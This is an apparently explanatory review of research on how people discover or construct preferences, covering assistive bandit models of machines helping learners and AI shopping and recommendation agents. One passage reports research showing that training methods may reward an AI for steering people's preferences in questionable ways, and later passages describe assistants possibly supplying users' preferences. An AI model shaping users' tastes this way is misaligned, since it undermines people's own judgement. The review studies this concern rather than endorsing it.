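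In one experiment, 646 people online were assigned tastes for ten imaginary fruits. Each fruit was worth between 50 and 80 points to each participant, and that value never changed. Participants did not know the values, but saw a starting guess for each fruit that could be wrong by up to 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, they had enough money for three or six items and could buy any fruit on offer that round. They could also always buy bread, which they knew was worth 65 points. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. Participants kept their earnings, about $4.80 on average.

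People tried most of the fruits, but often not all. Among those with 20 rounds, half had tried everything by the end, and 58% had tried everything that was worth more than bread to them. Most had stopped exploring, since 86% bought nothing new in the last three rounds. People were less likely to have tried fruits that were rarely on offer or that came with a low starting guess, and those with less money to spend tried fewer fruits.

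Over time, participants came to undervalue the goods. Suppose two fruits are both worth 70 points to someone, but her starting guesses are 90 and 50. She buys the one that looks better than bread and finds that it is worth 70. She never buys the other, so she still believes it is worth 50. Her guesses were right on average at the start, but their average is now 10 points too low. In the experiment, the average error started close to zero. After 20 rounds, participants undervalued the goods by 2 points on average, and those they had never tried by 15 points.

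In round 20, between 12% and 33% of participants had no further reason to explore but had missed a fruit worth more than bread. The range depends on how adventurous a sensible person is assumed to be. Losses were modest in this experiment, and people with 20 rounds earned about 90% of the maximum. However, nothing they could miss was worth more than 80 points.

Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with undiscovered tastes. In 21% of all choices, participants bought something they had already tried although they knew something better was on offer. Most of these errors were small, but they mean that people would still choose somewhat inconsistently even if they knew their tastes completely.

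Delaney and colleagues created the tastes in their experiment, so it shows what discovery would look like if real tastes exist before people try things, but not whether they do. A person's choices become stable once she stops trying new things, whether or not she has found what she likes best. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), by the same three economists, reaches this conclusion mathematically and adds that the loss from poor choices falls over time but may never disappear. Choices that stay the same over time are therefore weaker evidence of a discovered preference than they seem.

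### Estimating a taste from mixed experiences

In the fruit experiment, one purchase revealed exactly what a fruit was worth. Real experiences are harder to interpret. After a good day's walk, a person has to work out how much the boots, the weather and the company each contributed to her enjoyment. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models someone who does this as a statistician would.

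Suppose a walker eats almonds and raisins, sometimes separately and sometimes as a mix with one portion of each. Her enjoyment of snack t is

u<sub>t</sub> = α + β<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1t</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2t</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>

Here α is how she would feel without a snack, which she knows. The x's are the portions of almonds and raisins, and the β's are how much she truly likes a portion of each, which she doesn't know. The last term, ε, is luck, such as her mood that day. It averages zero and has variance σ², a measure of how much it jumps around. She picks the values of β that best fit all her past snacks:

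β̂ = (X′X)<sup>−1</sup>X′(u − α)

X is a table with one row for each snack and one column for each food, and u − α lists how much each snack improved on having none. X′X counts the snacks that contained each food and the snacks that contained both. If she has only ever eaten almonds, the formula reduces to the average of her past enjoyment above α. Her uncertainty about the two tastes is

Var(β̂) = σ²(X′X)<sup>−1</sup>

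A smaller variance means she knows the taste more precisely. Suppose σ² = 1 and she eats eleven snacks, six of almonds alone and five of raisins alone. Then X′X has 6 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the variances are 1/6 for almonds and 1/5 for raisins.

Now suppose she has the mix ten times and almonds alone once. Almonds appear in 11 snacks, raisins in 10 and both together in 10, so, writing each matrix row by row,

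X′X = [11, 10; 10, 10]

(X′X)<sup>−1</sup> = [1, −1; −1, 1.1]

| Eleven snacks | Variance for almonds | Variance for raisins |
|---|---|---|
| Almonds alone six times, raisins alone five times | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Mix ten times, almonds alone once | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Mix eleven times | No estimate | No estimate |

The walker who mostly had the mix has eaten 21 portions instead of 11, but knows much less about each food. She can estimate the value of the pair accurately from her ten mixed snacks, but only the single snack of almonds helps her divide that value between the two foods. Her estimate for almonds therefore has a variance of 1, the same as if she had never eaten the mix. She estimates the value of raisins by subtracting her estimate for almonds from her estimate for the pair, so the variances add up to 1 + 1/10 = 1.1.

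If she always eats the two together, X′X has no inverse and the formula can't be computed. She could love almonds and be indifferent to raisins, or the reverse, and she would enjoy every snack just as much either way. Della Lena and colleagues had this problem when they applied the model to films, treating actors as the goods and box-office takings as the audience's enjoyment. In their data, Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint had appeared in exactly the same films, the Harry Potter series, so no calculation could separate their contributions.

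This doesn't matter if she only ever wants the mix, because her estimate for the pair has a variance of 0.1, compared with 0.37 for the walker who ate the foods separately. It becomes a problem when the shop runs out of the mix and she has to choose one food or the other. A long, consistent record of buying something can therefore be a poor guide to what the buyer would want if its parts were sold separately.

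### Why popular combinations teach less

Consider what the walker who has mostly had the mix should eat next. A twelfth snack changes her uncertainty as follows:

| Twelfth snack | Variance for almonds | Variance for raisins |
|---|---|---|
| The mix again | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Almonds alone | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Raisins alone | 0.52 | 0.52 |

She learns almost nothing from another mix, while eating either food alone roughly halves her uncertainty about both. Della Lena and colleagues prove this more generally. Among bundles of a fixed size, a person learns least from those that follow the strongest pattern in what she has already consumed together, and learns most in a single step from those that break it. In the long run, trying each good alone and equally often gives the smallest total error. A seller can use these results without knowing anything about her tastes, because they depend only on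 what she has consumed.

They apply the result to best-seller lists and similar recommendations, which they say repeat what is already popular and so limit what people learn. But the pattern in their model comes from one person's own history. Someone who has always avoided best-sellers may learn a great deal from one, far more than someone whose past purchases already look like everyone else's.

A seller who does know the buyer's errors can slow her learning even more. Suppose she overrates almonds by 0.2 and underrates raisins by 0.2. On average, a mix of the two tastes exactly as good as she expects, so she could eat it for years without having a reason to revise either estimate.

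Bundles can also help people discover things they undervalue. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that many people bought Microsoft Office for its word processor, undervalued the spreadsheet that came with it, and then found it useful. Bundling addresses the problem in the fruit experiment, where people never corrected a low opinion of something they refused to buy. A walker who thinks she dislikes raisins won't buy a bag of them, but she may eat them in a mix. The mix is a poor way to measure how much she likes raisins, but she may never try them otherwise.

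### When the taste itself changes

The model can produce behaviour that looks like construction. Suppose the walker who has mostly had the mix now eats almonds alone and enjoys them one point more than she expected. She raises her estimate for almonds by half a point and lowers her estimate for raisins by the same amount, although she hasn't just eaten any, because almonds now account for more of what she enjoyed in the mix. An observer would see her opinion of raisins change for no apparent reason. If she had always eaten the foods separately, her opinion of raisins would have stayed the same.

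Della Lena and colleagues present this as a rational explanation of shifting and inconsistent preferences, but it explains only some of them. At any moment, the walker has one estimate for each food, so she would rank the two foods the same way whether someone asked her to choose or to name a price. This doesn't explain why some people choose one bet but price the other higher, or why people's prices move with their social security numbers. The true values of β also never change in the model, and with enough varied experience, her estimates settle on those values whatever she believed at the start. The model therefore describes how people discover preferences, though the resulting behavior can look like construction.

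Some tastes change with experience. Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of beer, which most people find unpleasant at first. Many begin with sweeter, lighter beers and come to prefer bitter ones. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish this process from the one in their experiments. People who acquire a taste for bitterness come to want different trade-offs, while the participants seemed to become more precise about trade-offs they already cared about.

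The formula gives poor estimates when a taste changes with experience. Suppose a drinker's liking for a bitter beer starts at 2 and rises by one point each time she drinks it, reaching 8 the seventh time. Her estimate is the average of all seven, which is 5, although she now likes the beer at 8. Giving more weight to recent occasions would make her estimate follow the change more closely. But she could not have learned from her first taste that she would come to like the beer at 8. Simonson might reply that she was always disposed to acquire the taste. To test that, a researcher would have to identify the disposition before she first drank the beer.

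## Helping someone who is still learning what they like

Someone who doesn't yet know what she likes can still ask a machine to do her shopping. Most methods for building such a machine treat her requests as reports of a taste she already has. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) shows what can go wrong when she is still learning what she likes, and what the machine could do instead.

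### The assistive bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in the mathematics of learning, named after slot machines. Each arm pays out at its own average rate, which the player doesn't know. She can learn about an arm only by pulling it, and each pull of a poor arm costs her a pull of a good one. Researchers score her by regret, which is how much she loses by not pulling the best arm every time:

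regret = Σ (μ* − μ<sub>a(t)</sub>)

Here μ* is the average payout of the best arm, μ<sub>a(t)</sub> is the average payout of the arm she pulled in round t, and the sum runs over all rounds. If the best arm pays 0.8 on average and she pulls an arm that pays 0.5 for ten rounds, her regret is 3. A strategy is consistent if the average regret per round falls to zero in the long run.

In the assistive version, the payouts represent how much a person enjoys each option, and a machine makes the final pick. Each round has three steps:

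1. The person requests an option, based on what she has had so far and how much she enjoyed it.
2. The machine receives the request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person gets that option and feels the result. The machine gets no signal of how much she enjoyed it.

In this model, the person's tastes exist from the start and never change, so she discovers her preferences rather than constructing them. But the machine has to infer them from requests she makes while she is still guessing what she likes.

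### When copying her requests fails

Suppose the machine orders her lunch. Option A is the canteen, which she knows is worth 0.5 to her. Option B is a new noodle stall, which is worth 1 to her on 80% of days and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.8. She doesn't yet know how much the stall is worth to her.

A simple machine would order whatever she has requested most often. This works very well for someone who knows her own tastes. If she knows that noodles are better but asks for the canteen by mistake one day in ten, Proposition 1 in the paper puts a ceiling on the total regret to expect:

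0.3 / (√0.9 − √0.1)² = 0.75

Over a lifetime of lunches, the machine's errors would cost her less than one good bowl of noodles.

Now suppose she is learning, and always asks for the option with the better average so far. On the first day she tries noodles and they are bad, so their average is 0. On the second day she asks for the canteen. Each option now has one request, and the machine breaks the tie in favour of the latest. From the third day the canteen has more requests, so she never eats noodles again.

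She loses 0.3 a day this way. The probability of this happening is at least 0.2, because the first bowl is bad with probability 0.2 and other runs of bad luck can end the same way. Over 100 days, her expected loss is at least 6. The risk depends on how the machine breaks the tie. If it had ordered noodles on the second day, she would have needed two bad bowls in a row to get stuck this quickly, which has a probability of 0.04. Chan and colleagues sketch a general proof that such traps exist (Proposition 4) but give no figures.

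She would have got stuck without the machine too. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, gave the first general results on how following past averages fails. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives an example where it works, in which the averages of two options add up to a known total. If she knew that the canteen and noodle averages added up to 1.3, she could subtract the canteen's 0.5 and work out that noodles average 0.8.

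The machine adds false certainty. After 30 days it has 29 requests for the canteen and one for noodles. The Bradley-Terry formula, fitted to those requests, would score the canteen 3.4 points higher, although all the evidence against noodles comes from a single lunch.

### Rare trials of every option

The remedy in Proposition 2 is for the machine to set aside some rounds in advance for trying each option, whatever the person requests. These trials never stop, but they take up a shrinking share of the rounds. In all other rounds, the machine orders what she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this method is consistent as long as she asks most often for the option she has enjoyed most on average, even if some of her requests are random.

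Suppose the machine orders noodles on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The first bowl is bad, as before, and she asks for the canteen. On day 4 she gets noodles anyway and they are good, so their average rises to 0.5, equal to the canteen's. On day 9 they are good again, their average rises to 0.67, and from day 10 she asks for noodles. By day 17 she has asked for noodles nine times and the canteen eight times, so the machine switches to noodles.

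The chance that both of those trials go well is 64%. If they don't, she takes longer to change her mind. But by day 100 she has had nine more bowls since the bad one, and the chance that their average is still below 0.5 is about 2%. If noodles turn out to be worse, she loses little by trying them. For example, if they average 0.3, she loses 0.2 per trial, so the 100 trials in 10,000 days lose her an average of 0.002 a day.

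The proof doesn't establish how soon this works. At one a day, 10,000 lunches take 27 years, and someone who buys hiking boots every few years may never get enough trials.

The machine also overrides her on day 4, and she may dislike that. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) studies a gentler method, in which a shopping website offers discounts to people who are still learning their preferences. Each person then picks the option with the highest total of expected enjoyment and discount. After one bad bowl, our diner expects 0 from noodles and 0.5 from the canteen, so a discount on noodles worth more than 0.5 to her would get her to try them again. But the website in that model chooses discounts to increase its own reward, so it may discount something else.

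### Explore, observe, exploit

Chan and colleagues also trained machines on simulated people to find out what good assistance looks like. In one version, the machine starts each round by either picking an option itself or letting the person choose, and it can learn from her choices only if it lets her make some.

Through training, the machine learned to act in three phases. It first picked the options about equally often, so that the person got a good idea of each. Then it let her choose for a few rounds and observed her choices. Finally, it gave her the option she seemed to like best. A machine trained on people who already knew their tastes skipped the first phase.

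For the buyer of hiking boots, this would mean lending her several pairs, each for a weekend, before asking which she prefers. An assistant designed for people who already know what they like would ask her in the shop.

In the main experiment, simulated people chose among four options for 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 or 0, with a success rate drawn at random. Someone who knew the best option from the start would earn about 40 points on average. The table shows how many points the machine's help added or took away:

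| How the simulated person chose | Machine trained for that strategy | Machine trained for someone who already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with a random pick one time in ten | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stay after a good result, switch after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (choose each option as often as it seems likely to be the best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favour options that are still uncertain, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
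| A near-optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Treating a learner as someone who already knew what she liked left her worse off than no help in four of the five cases. Training for the right strategy helped everyone except the near-optimal planner, who had little to gain and lost some points because the training was imperfect.

The machine needs to know that a person is learning and have a good idea of how. People in the top row lost 2.18 points when the machine helping them was trained for Thompson sampling. The machine trained for the people in that row helped all four kinds of imperfect learner at least a little, so it might be a reasonable default. But Chan and colleagues tested only simple strategies, with no real people.

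### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

Someone who stays after every good result and switches after every bad one is a poor learner. Suppose the canteen also has good and bad days, in equal numbers. She leaves it after half of her visits and leaves the noodle stall after a fifth of them. In the long run she eats at the canteen on 2/7 of days and gets about 0.09 fewer good meals a day than if she always ate noodles. This loss never shrinks, because one bad bowl sends her back to the canteen however much she has learned about noodles.

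But the machine can infer every result from her requests. If it gave her noodles yesterday and she asks for them again, they were good, and if she asks for the canteen, they were bad. The machine can therefore use the best strategy available to someone who felt the results directly. Proposition 5 shows that she and the machine together can match the lowest possible regret. In the simulations, her regret with help was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help.

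By contrast, someone who chooses by her average past enjoyment, and has enjoyed 24 of 30 bowls of noodles, will ask for noodles tomorrow whether today's bowl was good or bad. The machine therefore can't tell from her request whether she liked today's bowl. Her method works better when she is learning on her own, but it gives the machine less information.

Proposition 6 generalises this. For a machine to pick the wrong one of four options no more than 10% of the time, the person's requests must carry at least (0.9 × 2) − 1 = 0.8 bits of information about which option is best. Across twelve variants of the strategies, regret with help tended to be lower when the first five requests carried more information (a correlation of −0.82).

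The advantage depends on the machine having the right model of her, and on her being able to ask for something without always getting it. When the machine carried out every choice it observed, switching after every bad result was less useful, because she had to accept the result of each switch.

Some people may behave a bit like this. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) cites research suggesting that people play rock-paper-scissors in roughly this way, but that is weak evidence about how they make everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch.

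### What a machine can learn by watching

Much of the research on assistance still assumes that the person knows what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines the problem as one where the person knows the objective and the robot doesn't. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets her preferences change every round, but she always knows the current ones.

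*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies a machine that watches a person learn what she likes but doesn't help her. It found that the less she explores, the less accurately an observer can estimate what each option is worth. The observer's smallest possible error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times she tries an option, so halving it would take four times as many lunches at a place she may dislike. Because good learners drop bad options quickly, the observer learns little about those options.

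Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove a stronger limit. If the observer can assume only that the person's average regret falls to zero, it can learn her favourite option but not, in general, how she ranks the others. Guessing that her favourite is whatever she chose last works nearly as well as her own choices do. But someone who eats at the canteen every day may hate everything else, or may like every place equally, so the observer can't work out from her choices where to send her if the canteen closes.

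An observer can recover a person's whole ranking of the options if she keeps choosing worse ones at a rate that depends on how much she likes them, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. This assumes that she keeps making mistakes that reveal her preferences.

In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover a learner's current beliefs about her options, which may be mistaken beliefs. Their method works while she is still switching between options, but once she picks the same one nearly every time, very different beliefs would produce the same behaviour.

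### When she misjudges what she felt

The assistive bandit assumes that the person registers each result correctly. A few later models loosen the assumptions about results. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) lets the machine observe the rewards and correct for a person's aversion to risk. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) covers people who observe only part of what happened.

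Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person with confirmation bias. The surer she is that the canteen is good, the more likely she is to remember a bad lunch there as a good one, which makes her surer still. They prove that she can stay with a worse option forever, even if she uses Thompson sampling, which would find the best option without the bias. Scheduled trials might not help. If she remembers nearly every canteen lunch as good, noodles that please her 80% of the time will still seem worse.

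They also consider a simpler bias that doesn't depend on her beliefs. Suppose she remembers half of all bad lunches as good. A place that pleases her 60% of the time will seem to please her 80% of the time, since 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8. She will make the same requests as an unbiased person who enjoys it 80% of the time, so no amount of watching can distinguish the two. This matters less than it sounds for choosing lunch, because the bias doesn't change how the options rank.

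Biechy and colleagues show that a machine can detect confirmation bias by making an option fail several times in a row. A biased person who was confident enough in the option to begin with keeps asking for it after an unbiased person would have given up. Whether a machine could detect this bias just by watching is an open question, and worth answering because few people want an assistant that deliberately makes their choices turn out badly to test them.

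### When the tastes themselves move

In the assistive bandit, trying an option changes what the person knows but not what she likes, and she learns as much from a lunch the machine picked as from one she chose herself. That seems reasonable for learning how food tastes, but not for anything she learns by doing. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models skill instead of taste, and finds that people who delegate can do better at first and worse later than if they had never had the AI.

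In several models, past choices change later preferences. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023), a recommender offers a person a menu of items, and how much she likes each one depends on what she has picked before. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) compares past choices to the scent trails that guide ants, where stronger choices leave stronger trails.

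Regret is hard to define in these models. The beer drinker's liking for a bitter beer rose from 2 to 8 as she drank it. Suppose she values lager at 5 throughout. Each bitter beer then adds 3 points of regret if we judge by her original taste, and each lager adds 3 if we judge by her later taste. Scheduled trials would turn her into someone who prefers bitter beer, and we can't use the formula to determine whether that helped her.

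*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem with a model in which a person can judge the same event differently before and after her preferences change, and the AI can influence the change. It shows that existing training methods may reward an AI for influencing people in questionable ways. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting that influence directly, for instance by allowing only changes that people would endorse on reflection. Applying this limit requires finding out what people would endorse, which is itself a preference that someone has to elicit.

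In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), people's tastes drift towards whatever an AI produces:

new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × what the AI produced

If β is 0.1 and the AI keeps producing the same thing, ten rounds close about 65% of the gap between a person's taste and the output, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Under some conditions, tastes and outputs lock in together. If our diner starts asking for noodles after a run of noodle lunches, the AI can't determine from her requests whether the lunches revealed her taste for noodles or created it.

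## Shopping agents and users who do not know what they want

The diner didn't know how much she would like noodles, but she did know that the noodle stall was an option. The buyer of hiking boots may not know how her options differ. The sole of a boot has rubber ridges called lugs, and their depth affects which ground she can safely walk on. If she has never heard of lugs, an assistant can't learn anything useful by asking how deep she would like them. If she guesses "medium" instead of admitting that she doesn't know, the assistant may start ruling out boots based on an answer that meant nothing to her.

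In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) use this example to criticise AI shopping agents, chatbots that ask customers what they want, search a catalogue and recommend products. They argue that developers usually build and test these agents for "expert users", who can state any preference when pressed. A beginner also has trouble at the end of the conversation, because even if the agent recommends the ideal boots, she can't tell them from similar pairs without a view on the features that set them apart.

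### Three kinds of product feature

Saracay and colleagues sort features by what a person needs before she can say what she prefers. They borrow the categories from economics:

- **Search features** are ones she can state when asked, such as her size or budget.
- **Experience features** are ones she can judge only when she sees examples. She may not know which neckline she likes until she has looked at several sweaters.
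- **Credence features** need an explanation. Few people can choose between viscose and lyocell, two kinds of fabric, without first learning how they differ.

An agent should therefore ask about the first kind, show examples of the second and explain the third. For lug depth, it might explain that deep lugs grip mud and shallow ones suit dry paths. The buyer can then work out what she wants from where she plans to walk. Width is harder, because examples in a chat help only with features that people can judge on a screen, and she can't tell from a photograph whether a boot will pinch her toes.

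CoPref, the model that Saracay and colleagues build on these categories, keeps a list of the features a shopper has a view about. The list starts short, and the agent adds a feature by mentioning it once in the right way. The shopper never forgets a preference or changes her mind. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies how real people behave.

### Twenty-five people shopping for a sweater

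To check the categories, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. The participants got questions about ten features, including price, material, neckline and shoulder style. For each one, they could write an answer, ask for examples, ask for an explanation or click "I don't care".

All 25 people asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People wrote down a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Every feature except gender fell into different categories for different people, so an agent can't use one fixed list of what to ask and what to explain.

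The first result is less striking than it sounds, because someone with a 30% chance of asking for help on each question, perhaps out of curiosity, would get through all ten without help only about 3% of the time.

The 85% and 75% come from a weak test. Any written answer counted as a preference, even "blue, I suppose" from someone who only wanted to get to the next question. Nobody asked the participants again a week later or gave them real sweaters to choose from, so the study can't show that their answers were stable or predicted what they would choose. It also had no comparison group who answered the same question twice without help. The test was too strict in one respect, because clicking "I don't care" counted as a settled preference at first but as a failure after participants had seen examples. Someone who looked at six necklines and realised she liked them all equally was therefore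 counted as having learned nothing.

### A simulated shopper looks for a dress

Saracay and colleagues then tested five AI models on CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers looking for clothes, films or books. Each shopper is based on a real customer or reviewer, and her target is the last item that person bought or rated at least four stars out of five. An AI model plays the shopper. A test has four stages:

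1. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns. It can ask 20 questions and show her ten products.
2. It searches the catalogue more thoroughly on its own.
3. It writes a report recommending five products.
4. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences on her list by then.

The agent and shopper succeed only if she picks her exact target.

In a longer sample conversation, a shopper asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a simple A-line dress, "nothing too fussy". When it asked about colour and budget, she leaned towards black but had no budget in mind. Once it had explained several fabrics, she wanted cotton. After seeing six dresses, she also wanted a collar, a gathered waist and a price under $40. The agent then found her target, a black cotton dress for $33.88. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended its conversation with the same shopper without showing her any dresses or finding the target.

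### How far the scores fall

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did very well when it received all of the shopper's preferences at the start. Its success rate fell in two steps as the shopper became less able to state them:

| What the shopper can tell the agent | Clothes | Films | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, before the conversation | 98% | 92% | 93% | 94.3% |
| Any preference the agent asks about | 70% | 51% | 33% | 51.3% |
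| Only preferences the agent has drawn out in the right way | 37% | 35% | 11% | 27.6% |

Nearly two-thirds of the headline fall from 94.3% to 27.6% already appears in the middle row, where asking was always enough. Most of the loss therefore came from having to find out so much in a short conversation. The remaining 24 points are the better estimate of how much an agent loses when some features need examples or explanations.

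Even that estimate depends on how the researchers used purchase histories to decide which features a shopper could state. If a customer had bought black clothes at more than twice the rate at which they appear in the catalogue, the simulated shopper could say she wanted black. If the customer had bought them at about the catalogue rate, the simulated shopper needed examples first, and if the customer had bought them at half that rate or less, she needed an explanation. Under this rule, only 14% of the clothes shoppers could name a price when asked, although the paper gives price as an example of a search feature. All 100 book shoppers needed an explanation before they could name an author. Real customers could surely answer many questions that these simulated shoppers could not.

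The highest score in any category was 56%, by GPT-5.2 for clothes. The best scores for films and books were 46% and 20%. These scores understate how well the models would serve a customer, because they require an exact match and count a nearly identical black dress as a failure. When Saracay and colleagues gave partial credit for similar products, the five models scored between 83 and 92 out of 100 for clothes. But a random pick from a rough search scored 68, because most clothes share many features, such as having no sequins.

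### Why the agents fail

Saracay and colleagues identify two causes of failure. Some reports left out or misdescribed features, so the shopper could not recognise her target even when it was on the list. More often, the agent had not helped her form enough preferences, so she could not choose between similar products and the agent searched for the wrong things. For clothes, GPT-5.2 put the target on its list 65% of the time, and the shopper picked it 56% of the time. In most of its failures, therefore, the target was not on the list.

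No agent drew out more than 54% of a shopper's preferences on average in any category, even though the instructions described all three kinds of feature and what to do about each. The agents asked plenty of questions but hardly ever explained a feature unless the shopper asked. GPT-5.2 used one in five of its questions to confirm something the shopper had already said. In a conversation about a black T-shirt, it asked eight questions in a row that began "Are you still set on".

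When the researchers replaced one model's product descriptions with complete ones, the share of preferences it drew out rose from 44% to 61%, and its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Drawing out preferences this way may be harder with people, because the simulated shopper can form several lasting preferences from a single message, while a person faced with a list of dozens of features might skim it and form none.

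### A want fixed before the first message

In CoShop, each shopper's preferences are the features of a target that the researchers fixed before the conversation, although Saracay and colleagues describe the shoppers as constructing preferences. As in most models of assistance, the shopper can only discover what she already wants. CoShop can therefore measure how well an agent uncovers existing preferences, but not how well it helps someone form them.

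Suppose a simulated shopper's target item is made of viscose, and the agent explains cotton and polyester. The shopper learns nothing, because an explanation counts only if it covers the fabric of her target. A real person who had just read that cotton is soft and breathable might well decide she wanted cotton.

The simulated shopper wanted "nothing too fussy", and GPT-5.2 sensibly asked whether it should rule out ruffles. She turned down six plain black dresses, mostly because they lacked a collar she had never mentioned, and then liked a dress with puff sleeves and a large collar trimmed with frills. A real customer could have reacted the same way. She could also have bought one of the plain dresses and been just as happy, but the benchmark would have scored that as a failure.

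A real customer bought the frilly dress, but the sales record can't show whether she wanted anything like it before she saw it. If she formed the preference in the shop, the benchmark treats the result of her choice as the reason she made it.

### Learning about one's own taste in music

Studies of real people give better evidence of whether talking to an AI changes what they know about their tastes. In *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems*, Yun and Lim (2025) asked 12 people in their twenties to get music recommendations from ChatGPT every day for three weeks. Each participant designed their own version of the chatbot. One asked for songs to match a photograph, and another gave the results of a personality test.

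Several participants said they had learned about their own taste. One mentioned feeling stressed and got an instrumental track, which calmed her more than she expected. She concluded that this kind of music would suit her when she wanted to feel calm again. Another could easily tell whether she liked a song but struggled to explain why. Reading about the song's genre, period and style helped her work out which parts she liked.

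These reports are encouraging, but they are only the participants' own accounts. The participants already listened to recommended music every day, and the study had no comparison group that kept a music diary without an AI. Yun and Lim also did not test whether people's new descriptions of their taste predicted which songs they would like later. They suggest a longer study, because three weeks was too short for the novelty to wear off or for tastes to develop fully.

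### Helping someone decide or deciding for her

The participant who had struggled to explain her taste also described a risk. When the system gave a convincing analysis of why she liked a song, she found herself thinking, "Ah, so this must be my taste." The participant who had liked the calming track worried that a song would be harder to judge objectively if it felt recommended just for her.

Other participants were less accepting of the system's account and compared it with what they heard. One man found the explanations useful even when he liked a song for different reasons. Another participant disagreed with the system's description of a song as refreshing and trusted the system less afterwards. The woman who accepted the analysis may have been right about her taste, but she would have sincerely recognised the preference as her own even if the system had created it, so her agreement doesn't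 show where the preference came from.

People can also mistake a fact about the system for a fact about themselves. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026), 9 of 12 participants said they had wanted something different from their social media feeds but couldn't say what. The participants then tried an assistant that described what they had been browsing and offered options to click, such as more travel posts. When told how much of the feed was about a few subjects, one participant said, "I didn't realize it was that skewed." Xie and Qi count this as growing self-awareness, but they had themselves filled about 80% of the feed with two or three subjects. Another participant learned that she had been pausing on travel posts, which was a fact about her own behavior. In the first round, all 12 clicked an option instead of typing, so they first expressed what they wanted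 in the assistant's words.

An experiment could test whether an assistant helps shoppers work out what they want or supplies the preference itself. In the dress conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained four kinds of fabric and then recommended cotton or jersey. Researchers could give two groups of shoppers the same facts, recommend cotton to one group and jersey to the other, and compare what they then wanted. If both groups gave similar answers, their preferences came from the facts and their own aims. If each group wanted the fabric recommended to it, the assistant supplied at least part of the preference. The experiments with social security numbers relied on a similar comparison. Following a recommendation can still be reasonable, because the assistant may know more about fabrics than the shopper does.

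The researchers could also ask the shoppers again after they had worn the clothes. People discover a bad song recommendation within minutes and a bad recommendation for lug depth on the first wet hillside. But a shopper who came to want toxin-free clothing because an assistant recommended it may never notice any difference when she wears it, so her experience would give her no reason to revise the preference.

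## What choices tell an AI agent that instructions do not

A shopper who can't say what she wants may still show it by what she buys, so an assistant could work from her last few purchases instead of asking about fabric. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference, and one reported in words or numbers a stated preference. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared how well each guides an AI agent that chooses on someone's behalf. In their example, a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it.

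### Thirteen choices and a set of instructions

Ellis and Huang used lotteries instead of flights. Each subject went through four steps:

1. She chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs.
2. She wrote instructions, in her own words, for an AI agent that would face similar lotteries on her behalf. She could look back at her choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on it.
3. She decided whether the agent should work from her choices or her instructions.
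4. She chose between the lotteries in 13 new pairs herself.

The new choices were the standard for judging the agents. Subjects didn't know this, so they had no reason to stick to their instructions to make an agent look accurate. Each set of 13 pairs contained two easy ones, five hard ones and six that tested for a well-known departure from the standard theory of choice under risk.

Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One saw only the subject's first 13 choices, and the other saw only her instructions. Subjects earned $5 for finishing, plus the outcome of one lottery. A computer drew that lottery at random from four sets of decisions: the subject's own new choices, the choices each of the two agents made for her, and the choices of the agent she had picked. An AI's decision therefore set her bonus three times out of four, which gave her a reason to choose honestly and write her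 instructions carefully.

In total, 296 adults in the United States finished the experiment. Ellis and Huang dropped 6 whose instructions gave no information about their preferences (one wrote "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into their instructions, which left 267.

### A lead of less than half a question

| What the prediction used | Share of new choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
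| Two of her easy choices | 68% |
| Her own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 of her choices | 74% |
| A standard economic formula fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

The agent that saw a person's choices scored about three percentage points higher than the agent that saw instructions. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Most of both agents' scores came from knowing what people in general tend to choose. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the person, seeing instructions added six points and seeing choices added nine.

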